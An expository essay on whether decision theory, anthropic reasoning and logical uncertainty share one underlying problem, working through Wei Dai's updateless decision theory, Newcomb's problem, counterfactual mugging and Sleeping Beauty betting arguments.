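# Decision theory, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty: does their interlocking point to one underlying problem?

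## What are the three problems, and what is claimed about them?

Decision theory, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty are three topics in the theory of rational agents, where an agent is anything that acts on beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about what follows from one's own existence, or from not knowing which of several observers one is. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or mathematics settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out, such as whether a particular remote digit of pi is even.

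Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, came to the three topics one after another. In 1997, as he recalled in the discussion under his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), he was thinking about how people would deal with probabilities once it became possible to copy minds. In 2009 he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), which says that an agent should follow the plan that is best as judged before it observes anything. UDT changed how its followers pose anthropic puzzles, and nobody can complete it without an account of logical uncertainty. These connections raise the suspicion that the three seemingly unrelated topics are facets of one underlying problem.

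### Decision theory

Most work in decision theory starts from expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which reflects how much the agent wants that outcome, and gives each possible state of the world a probability. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of its utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*), summed over the states *s*.

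Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. A walker values a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a walk without one at 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the walker should take it. The LessWrong entry *Decision Theory* describes expected utility calculations as usually intractable in practice.

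The walker's choice is not connected to the weather. The formula becomes ambiguous when the choice and the state of the world are connected, as in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor with an excellent record places two boxes in front of a chooser. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and has left it empty if it forecast that the chooser would take both.

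Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces P(*s*) in the formula with P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

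Under causal decision theory (CDT), an act's value depends only on what it would cause. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the box. Let *p* be the probability that the million is there. Taking only that box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both whatever *p* is.

Each side has an argument that the other finds hard to answer. The argument for taking both boxes is that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise it, whatever the friend saw. The argument for taking one is that people who do so mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of irrationality, and they offer a counterexample to EDT. In it, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste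 for smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, so EDT, applied in the simplest way, would have a person give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, even though giving it up doesn't change whether they have the gene.

Some readers doubt that there is anything to solve. A commenter on LessWrong's *Decision Theory FAQ* argued that the standard formulation of Newcomb's problem is inconsistent or underspecified, because the subjects make no real choices from the predictor's point of view. Another, replying to Dai in 2012, compared the predictor's model of the chooser to a second robot arm wired to the same controller. The commenter argued that an engineer would use one variable for both arms, and that it is normal to say the predictor forecast one box *because* the algorithm returned one box. Dai asked whether the commenter would also dismiss the work of John von Neumann and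 Oskar Morgenstern, who derived expected utility from axioms about preference, or Aristotle's first steps in formal logic.

The engineer's remark is closer to Dai's view than the engineer seems to have intended. If the predictor's forecast and the chooser's act are results of the same computation, the chooser needs to know what would follow if that computation gave one output rather than another. UDT starts from this question, which is partly about mathematics.

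### Anthropic reasoning

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, but in some situations the rules for assigning them give no answer. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters tell Beauty the plan and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

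Adam Elga, a philosopher who brought the puzzle to wide attention in 2000, argued for 1/3. When Beauty wakes, she could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday likelier than Tuesday, so the two tails situations must be equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the experimenters wake her on Monday in either case and could just as well wait until that night to toss the fair coin. Heads-and-Monday must therefore be as probable as tails-and-Monday, which gives all three situations a probability of 1/3. Long-run frequencies fit this answer. In 1,000 repetitions, about 500 tosses land heads and produce 500 wakings, while the other 500 or so produce 1,000 wakings, so about a third of all wakings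 occur in runs where the coin lands heads.

David Lewis replied in 2001 in favour of 1/2. He argued that Beauty was already certain on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing on waking that bears on the toss, and her probability should not change. This answer runs into difficulty when the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. On Lewis's view heads-and-Monday has probability 1/2 and each tails situation has 1/4, so her probability of heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Lewis accepted this. Elga's answer has a problem too, since Beauty moves from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, although she could predict the change and nothing has surprised her. Long-run frequencies do not settle the matter, because half of all tosses land heads but the dispute is over whether to count tosses or wakings. Bets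 do not settle it either, because the break-even odds depend on whether Beauty pays once per toss or once per waking.

The two answers are instances of general principles that Nick Bostrom discussed at length in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in her reference class, the set of observers she counts as relevantly like herself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she weights the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it who she could be. Both principles can be applied to Beauty if each waking is treated as a separate observer. SSA then leaves heads and tails at 1/2 each, with the tails probability split between its two wakings. SIA gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 2, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3.

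SSA's result depends on the reference class. Suppose the class also includes *N* wakings of people outside the experiment. The chance that a random member of the class is one of Beauty's wakings is then 1/(*N* + 1) if the coin landed heads and 2/(*N* + 2) if it landed tails. The probability of heads is 1/2 when *N* = 0 and 2/5 when *N* = 2, and it approaches 1/3 as *N* grows. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class. SIA avoids this problem but has another, which is that it favours any theory on which there are more observers in one's own situation. If two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, a follower of SIA should be nearly certain of the one with a trillion times as many such observers, even without further observations.

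### Logical uncertainty

Beauty does not know where she is in the world. A reasoner can also be uncertain despite knowing everything relevant about the world, because it has not done some calculation. Standard probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty. It assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and the set of all possible worlds has probability 1. A logical truth holds in every possible world, so it also has probability 1. If A entails B, then B holds in every world where A does, so B must be at least as probable as A. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them, however long the proof.

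Let E be the claim that the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi is even. The standard axioms of mathematics imply either E or its negation, so the rules of probability require E to have probability 1 or 0. Someone with no way to compute the digit would naturally answer 1/2, which breaks those rules. The rules also don't allow anyone to learn from a proof, because a theorem already has probability 1 before anyone proves it, and conditioning on a statement with probability 1 leaves every other probability unchanged.

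Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. No real reasoner can meet it. Enough time and memory would let a reasoner compute any digit of pi, but would not let it settle every question in mathematics, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms. A machine can list the theorems and will reach each of them eventually, but no general method can tell whether a statement not yet on the list will ever appear.

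Even if the standard is an ideal that people approach as best they can, it gives no guidance to anyone who falls short of it. The usual defence of the probability axioms is that an agent who violates them will accept bets that lose for certain. An agent who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if E is true is indeed certain to lose if E is false. But only a bookmaker who had computed the digit could set out to exploit the agent, because a bookmaker as ignorant as the agent would not know which side of the bet to take. Still, 1/2 seems a sensible probability that the digit is even and 0.99 does not, and standard probability theory gives no reason for the difference.

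This matters for choice, since an agent can be unsure what its options lead to merely because it has not worked out their consequences. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai noted that an agent cannot in general be certain about the consequences of a choice, because it is not "logically omniscient", and he called handling this uncertainty an open problem. His design left the job to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Three years later he gave the example of a machine that has to make reasonable decisions involving P = NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

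### The argument from interlocking

As described so far, the three problems are independent of one another. Elga and Lewis did not need a view on Newcomb's problem to disagree, and the difficulty about theorems arises even for an agent that never makes a choice. The case for treating the three together is as follows.

1. The problems depend on one another. Attempts to solve one of them keep requiring answers to the others.
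2. A common core is the best explanation of this dependence.
3. The common core is a general ability, namely philosophical competence: the ability to reason well about questions that have no established method of solution.
4. Researchers should therefore study that ability directly, rather than work through the problems one at a time. The name for this study is metaphilosophy.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from what Dai wrote and said between 2009 and 2026, and those sources support some of its steps better than others.

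The claim of dependence has the most support. Dai's 2012 list of the problems that motivated UDT includes Sleeping Beauty, logical uncertainty and Newcomb's problem. His *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven problems that the theory leaves open. Two of them are whether rival approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, as UDT implies, and how to define statements about what would follow if a computation gave a different output.

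The texts offer much less support for a common core. In a discussion under *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Dai wrote that decision theory seems "constrained by having to simultaneously solve so many problems" that progress in it is easier to detect than elsewhere in philosophy, though he granted that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against this. His remark is about checking answers, and problems can constrain one another without sharing a subject, as crossword clues do. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his catalogue of neglected problems, lists probability theory, decision theory and metaphilosophy as separate entries.

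The last two steps come from a different line of thought, in which philosophy is what people do with questions that no established method can answer. Dai set this out in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), but he had reached the practical conclusion earlier. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) he argued that to build a safe, advanced AI, people must either solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy or work out how philosophy is done and program an AI to do it. He thought the second would be slightly easier. *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), an interview on the podcast of the research group Forethought, discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future.

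*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), an autobiographical piece by Dai, comes closest to giving the whole argument in one place. Dai wrote that he took up probability theory at about 20 and met puzzles about copying, forgetting and not knowing one's place in the world. At about 25 he turned to decision theory, because von Neumann and Morgenstern had traced probability back to it. At about 35 he asked where decision theory comes from, answered that it seems to come from philosophers trying to do philosophy, and moved on to metaphilosophy. He concluded that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", since one would arrive there from any nontrivial problem that prompts questions about its own foundations. If that is right, the interlocking of these particular problems adds nothing to the argument, because an interest in the foundations of chemistry would lead to the same place. One reader similarly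 complained that the concept is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about anything reaches it by definition. The four-step argument is more ambitious because it treats the interlocking itself as evidence.

The argument's steps can fail separately. The dependence between the problems might be a product of UDT, so that an agent with a different decision theory could settle Sleeping Beauty without a view about pi. Or the dependence might be real but have a more ordinary explanation than a common core: all three problems use probabilities, and all three arise when theorists drop the assumption of an unlimited reasoner who stands outside the world and knows its own position. If there is a common core, it might be a subject rather than an ability. Electricity and magnetism turned out to be one subject, and physicists needed equations to describe it, not a theory of what makes a good physicist.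 Even if a general ability does lie behind all three problems, studying it directly may be a poor way to understand it. People learned much of what they know about proof by proving things, long before logicians studied proof itself.

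## How does an agent choose without updating on what it sees?

A textbook Bayesian agent first updates, revising its probabilities by conditioning on what it has observed, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. Updateless decision theory leaves out the first step, but its agent still uses evidence, as Dai's original algorithm shows.

### Dai's algorithm

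In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai described the agent as a computer program with source code S. The program receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensor data, and has to return an output string Y, which is its decision. Dai framed the choice as a question of what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other string Z.

When S returns Y on input X, any program that runs S on X as a step directly receives Y and continues from there. Other consequences follow by logic alone. If a separate program S′ always gives the same output as S, then S′ must also return Y on X, even if it runs far away and no signal passes between them. UDT treats the predictor in Newcomb's problem as such a program, so if the chooser returns "one box", the predictor forecast "one box".

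To connect this with the physical world, Dai treated the universe as a very large program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent does not know which program the universe is, so it has a list of programs it cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩. Each program has an execution history, E1 for P1 and so on, which is the complete record of what happens when it runs. A utility function U assigns a number to each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. On receiving X, the agent does the following.

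1. It takes a possible output Y and estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on input X. These estimates form a probability distribution, P_Y.
2. It multiplies the probability of each combination by its utility and adds up the results: Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).
3. It repeats this for every possible output and returns the one with the largest sum.

The probabilities in P_Y represent uncertainty about what the programs would do, which comes from unfinished calculations. Uncertainty about which program is the real universe is represented in the agent's preferences. If what the agent wants in one program does not depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum of separate utilities, one for each program, and the weights act as prior probabilities.

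The agent never changes the weights it gives to programs. Some programs never run S on X and have no logical connection to its output. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes these programs as adding only a constant term to the sum, which is the same whatever Y is. The agent can therefore leave them out of the comparison without setting their probability to zero.

### Counterfactual mugging

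Leaving a program out because the choice cannot affect it is different from leaving it out because the evidence contradicts it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009), published earlier that year, poses a case that shows the difference. Omega, a perfectly honest being that is very good at predicting choices, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent learns of this arrangement after the toss, when Omega reports heads and asks for the $100.

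Dai wrote this as a short program in which the agent's balance starts at 100. If utility equals the balance and Omega predicts correctly, the two possible policies have these results.

| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse when asked | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The UDT agent pays, and Omega does not have to predict perfectly for this to hold. Paying costs 50 on average, because the agent hands over 100 in half of the cases. Each percentage point that paying adds to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth 50 on average, so paying is the better policy if it raises that chance by more than one point.

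An agent that updates before choosing refuses to pay. Once it learns that the coin landed heads, it assigns tails zero probability, so the $10,000 branch drops out of its calculation. It compares a balance of $0 if it pays with $100 if it refuses. CDT and EDT agents both reason this way, unless they suspect that they might be part of Omega's prediction.

Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to be someone who pays. Nesov imagined it signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it ever refused Omega. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this conflict between earlier and later preferences dynamic inconsistency, and compares it to setting an early alarm in the evening and hitting snooze in the morning. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding. An updating agent that foresaw offers like Omega's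 is not reflectively consistent, because it would have a reason to rewrite itself. A UDT agent would pay anyway, so it doesn't need the contract. Reflective consistency was the main attraction of UDT for people thinking about AI, since a program that can edit its own code might act on a reason to rewrite itself, and self-modification is risky.

An agent that follows CDT or EDT would not rewrite itself to always pay, because whether it wants to commit depends on when it gets the chance. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent. A CDT agent will commit to paying if it can do so before the scan, because the commitment will influence the prediction. After the scan it will decline, even if nobody has yet seen the coin, because it can no longer change the prediction. An EDT agent would still commit at that point, since it regards its choice as evidence of what Omega predicted, and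 would refuse only after learning that the coin had landed heads.

A commenter on Dai's post reached the UDT answer by imagining that the agent's creator had unlimited time to fill in a table listing the best output for every possible input. The entry for Omega's request for the money would be "give $100", because the creator fills in the table without knowing how the coin will land.

### Why the agent can still learn from evidence

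Dai's second example shows that an agent can learn even if it never revises its weights. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability *p* that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ *p* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *p*) if it is white, so a perfect score is zero and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A Bayesian states the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

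Dai's agent gets the same numbers in a different way. It looks for the function from histories of draws to predictions that has the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. The function's prediction after one red ball affects the score only in orders that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, so the best prediction is the *p* that maximises (4/9) log₂ *p* + (5/9) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 4/9. The agent scored −7.98 in total in Dai's sample run and would score the same for any other order, whereas an agent that always answered 1/2 would score −10.

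The example generalises. Write π(*o*) for what a policy π does after observation *o*. If the payoff in each possible world depends only on what the agent does in that world, the ex ante expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(*o*) × [ Σ P(*s* | *o*) × U(π(*o*), *s*) ],

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over states of the world. Each observation has its own bracket. The policy is best when every bracket is as large as possible, and a Bayesian who has seen *o* is maximising the bracket for *o*. This agreement is one of the standard arguments for conditioning: *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Ghirardato that, under standard axioms, conditioning is the only way of updating that keeps later choices in line with earlier plans.

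Counterfactual mugging breaks the assumption behind the formula, because the payoff on tails depends on π(heads). What the agent does on heads affects both brackets, and an agent that looks only at the heads bracket misses the larger effect, which is on tails. Copying and memory loss can also break the assumption, because one output then applies to several situations at once. This is why UDT is relevant to anthropic puzzles.

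### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's 2009 algorithm searched for the best output for the input it actually received. He assumed that separate searches for different inputs would together produce the best overall policy, because each search accounts for its logical links to the others. In 2010 he found a case in which they do not.

Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry B implies B, and the copies get nothing whatever they do. If instead A implies B and B implies A, both options appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses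 A, so they get nothing.

A reader defended the original version by noting that a designer could build an agent whose mathematical intuition already included S(1) = A and S(2) = B, and that agent would collect the money. Another reader called this cheating, because the designer would have chosen the strategies by hand and then described them as intuition.

Dai's repair, known as UDT1.1, has the agent put its input aside and compare policies. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and here there are four:

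| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are tied, and a fixed rule, such as taking the first in the list, picks "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B". Both copies run the same calculation, so they reach the same policy. Each then looks up its own number and acts accordingly.

McAllister (2011) set out the two versions formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In the original, a function M(X, Y, E) gives the probability of the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. In the repaired version, M(*f*, E) gives their probability if the algorithm implemented the whole input-output mapping *f*. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* that maximises Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), and on receiving X it returns *f*\*(X). The maximisation does not involve X, so the agent needs to do it only once. But the search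 can be large, because two possible outputs and *n* possible inputs give 2ⁿ mappings, more than a billion when *n* is 30.

The repair also relies on the copies having the same source code and the same preferences. Dai suspected that the case was discouraging for agents that differ in both. He had hoped such agents could reach a good and fair outcome by tracing the logical links between their decisions, but those links were not enough even for an agent dealing with its own copy.

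### Two gaps in the algorithm

Dai named two open problems in his own proposal. The first is the "mathematical intuition subroutine", which must handle logical uncertainty to produce P_Y. The average of 5,050 in counterfactual mugging depends on this subroutine concluding that if S returned "give $100" on heads, Omega's prediction would probably be "give $100" too. Nothing else in UDT supplies this conclusion. An agent running the same algorithm with a subroutine that treated the prediction as unrelated to the agent's output would calculate that paying loses 50 on average, and refuse. The second problem is the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty, which Dai called a temporary placeholder.

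The other gap is how to translate preferences into programs. In Dai's mugging program, the agent wants to increase a variable called the balance. The program that is our universe, if there is one, has no such variable, so someone would have to specify which patterns in its execution history count as money, or as a person being well. The task grows with the list of programs, and Dai thought that by default the list should cover all of mathematics, because he could not rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists physically.

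### Should anyone pay Omega?

Even if both gaps were filled, many people would still refuse to hand over the $100, for a reason Nesov himself stated. The coin has already landed, the $10,000 will never arrive, and whoever pays is $100 poorer. He ruled out the easy reasons to pay by stipulating that the agent will never meet Omega again and that the coin is deterministic, so there are no parallel worlds worth caring about in which it landed the other way. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, describes a similar oddity in a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent second box. The chooser can see a million dollars in the box, but under the theory this is irrelevant to the choice.

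The most common reply is that Omega might just as easily have said that it would have handed over $10,000 had it not predicted a refusal. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the time comes. The objector can accept that this disposition is worth having and still refuse to pay, just as someone can agree that a signed contract would be worth having without owing money under one they never signed. The objector judges an act by what it will bring about from now on, while UDT ranks policies by their average result over all the situations they cover. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that an agent that chooses policies can always act as though it were conditioning on its observations, while an agent that conditions cannot always act as though it were choosing policies. The policy-chooser therefore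 never does worse when judged ex ante, but the two sides disagree about whether to judge ex ante.

Another reply to the objector is that paying can make sense even at the moment the agent is asked for the money. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, started from the view that there is no difference in principle between a person and a functionally identical automaton. If Omega predicts by running such an automaton when the coin lands tails, then the person asked for $100 might be the automaton, and paying might earn the $10,000. Even an agent that updates could then decide to pay. But this works only if the automaton is detailed enough to be in the agent's position and cares about the person outside. The argument also does not vindicate UDT in general. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, under certain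 assumptions, some problems have a best ex ante policy that CDT cannot reproduce with any theory of self-location.

A modified game gives a stronger argument for paying. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer whichever way it lands, while someone who cares only about the branch they are in, and always refuses, gets nothing. An objector can reply that paying here requires no concern for imaginary selves, because people who expect to act alike in both cases can take their own payment as a sign that Omega predicted payment. Omega can weaken that inference by asking for $200 on tails, so that the two cases are no longer alike. In the original mugging, paying is better only on average, and an agent that truly cares only about its own branch makes no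 mistake by its own standards when it refuses.

The problem also arises without superhuman predictors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to her opponent. The opponent then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she sees that her card is low, her best move is to show it and lose nothing. But an opponent who knows that she shows low cards will conclude that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever the card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, her opponent can only say 1/2, and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, and the benefit comes only in the deals where her card is high.

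These arguments take the ex ante point of view as given, but an agent could judge from many earlier moments. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *q* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying gains $4,950 × (1 − *q*) on average and a policy of refusing gains $10,000 × *q*, so paying is better only when *q* is below about 33%. Nesov replied that the commitment covers exactly the situation he had described, in which Omega has appeared and No-mega has not. But an agent that uses this fact to dismiss No-mega needs a reason not to use the coin's result as well.

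In Dai's algorithm, the weights written into the code settle the matter, and they give No-mega as much influence as the designer thought it deserved. *Embedded Agency* points out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. People have no such weights, and someone who first hears of Omega when it asks for the money has no earlier opinion about it to consult.

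## What happens to anthropic puzzles when the agent does not update?

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an agent that updates has to settle how probable heads is on waking before it can act, because its expected utilities depend on that probability. An updateless agent can skip this question. Beauty's wakings all feel the same, so under any policy she will do the same thing on Monday and Tuesday. To compare policies, she needs only Sunday's probability of 1/2 for heads, which both halfers (who keep that number on waking) and thirders (who move to 1/3) accept. But if the coin lands tails, she acts twice, and she has to decide how to count the two results.

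### Selling Beauty a ticket

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) asks the most Sleeping Beauty should pay for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A machine offers her the ticket every time she wakes.

Let the price be *x*. On heads Beauty buys one ticket and loses *x*. On tails she buys two and gains 1 − *x* on each. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, the policy of buying is worth

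1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive for any price below 2/3. If she averages over her wakings instead, it is worth

1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

and she should stop buying at 1/2. A thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and a halfer gives it 1/2, so the two ways of counting reproduce the prices one would expect from the two camps. Yet the Beauty who sums and the Beauty who averages agree on every probability they use. They disagree about whether a gain that happens twice counts double.

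Summing suits a Beauty who is devoted to a cause, since the winnings from both wakings go into the same fund, or one who wants to maximize the total wellbeing of all her versions. Averaging suits one who cares about how well off her versions are on average.

The price a selfish Beauty should pay is harder to determine. Armstrong examined her in a variant called the incubator, in which nobody goes to sleep on Sunday. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. The two possible people are called Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, each is equally likely to be the one created, so the three cases are Sleeping Beauty alone (probability 1/4), Snow White alone (1/4) and both (1/2). On tails, Sleeping Beauty values only her own gain of 1 − *x*. On heads, she loses *x* if she exists, but it is unclear how she should value the case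 in which only Snow White exists. If selfishness means caring about a particular body, that case is worth 0 to her, and buying is worth 1/2 − 3*x*/4, which again gives a price of 2/3. If it means caring about a particular psychology, the lone Snow White's loss counts because she has that psychology, and the price falls to 1/2.

| What each version cares about | Highest price for the ticket |
|---|---|
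| A cause that all the winnings serve | 2/3 |
| The total wellbeing of all versions | 2/3 |
| The average wellbeing of all versions | 1/2 |
| Herself, as a body | 2/3 |
| Herself, as a psychology | 1/2 |

Armstrong argued from three principles, ranked from most to least intuitive, that a waking Beauty should do what looked best beforehand. The first is that an agent can commit its future self to a decision, unless the future self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. This covers the original experiment when Beauty cares about a cause or about all her versions. The second is that how a problem came about does not affect the right choice, so the creatures in the incubator should act like copies of someone who had planned for them. Armstrong motivated this by asking whether Beauty, having forgotten her life before Monday, should pay to get the memories back just long enough to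 decide. It seems she should not. The third is that two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs call for the same choice. Only the selfish cases need this principle, and Armstrong granted that a follower of CDT could object to it, because it treats the copies' decisions as linked although neither causes the other.

The reference-class problem for the self-sampling assumption (SSA) has a counterpart here. Suppose the averaging Beauty also cares about *N* people outside the experiment. Buying then raises the average by 2(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 2) on tails and lowers it by *x*/(*N* + 1) on heads, which gives a break-even price of (2*N* + 2)/(3*N* + 4). This price equals the probability of tails under SSA when the reference class contains *N* wakings of outsiders, and it rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as *N* grows. Armstrong compared the reference-class problem to a familiar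 complaint about average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. The complaint is that anyone who uses an average has to say whom it covers.

### Which updating agents do as well?

An agent that updates needs both a credence and a rule for turning it into a choice. If Beauty follows CDT when she wakes, she counts only the ticket she is being offered, because buying it does not cause her to buy the other one. If she follows EDT, she infers from her purchase that she buys on the other day too, so she counts both tickets on tails. Two credences and two rules give four combinations.

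| Credence in heads | Decision rule | Value of buying at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | CDT | 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | CDT | 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | EDT | 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | EDT | 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* | 4/5 |

Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each waking he sells her one that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10. On tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. She loses 5 either way. A halfer following CDT regards each bet as fair and would accept it for the smallest inducement. A halfer following EDT refuses the bet on waking, because she expects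 that accepting means winning 10 on heads and losing 20 on tails.

In the doctoral thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), Briggs constructed a matching Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking, she is offered a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads (15 − 20 = −5) or tails (−15 + 5 + 5 = −5). She thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and expects to win 5 on both days if it is tails, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0 and accepts it if a tiny amount is added to the payoff.

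Briggs also proved that the other two combinations, the thirder with CDT and the halfer with EDT, are safe from any such book. Write P(W) for the ordinary probability of a possible world W, N(W) for the number of Beauty's wakings in it, and X(W) for what one bet gains there. An agent is safe if she accepts a bet exactly when

Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0.

A thirder's credences already include the factor N(W), the number of wakings, and CDT doesn't add it again. A halfer's credences leave it out, but EDT multiplies each gain by it. A halfer who follows CDT therefore never counts the wakings, while a thirder who follows EDT counts them twice and offers 4/5 for the ticket. Summing the gains, weighted by prior probability and N(W), also gives the ex ante value of a policy to someone who adds up all her gains, so a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT both indirectly choose that person's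 best policy.

The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way whenever her situation feels the same, that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about how the coin landed, and that a bet affects nothing beyond its stated payoff. Armstrong pointed out that arguments of this kind also assume something about how much the versions of Beauty value one another. A Beauty who averages over her versions does not suffer a sure loss from Hitchcock's bets by her own reckoning. She counts the two losses of 10 on tails as one, so she comes out 5 ahead if the coin lands tails.

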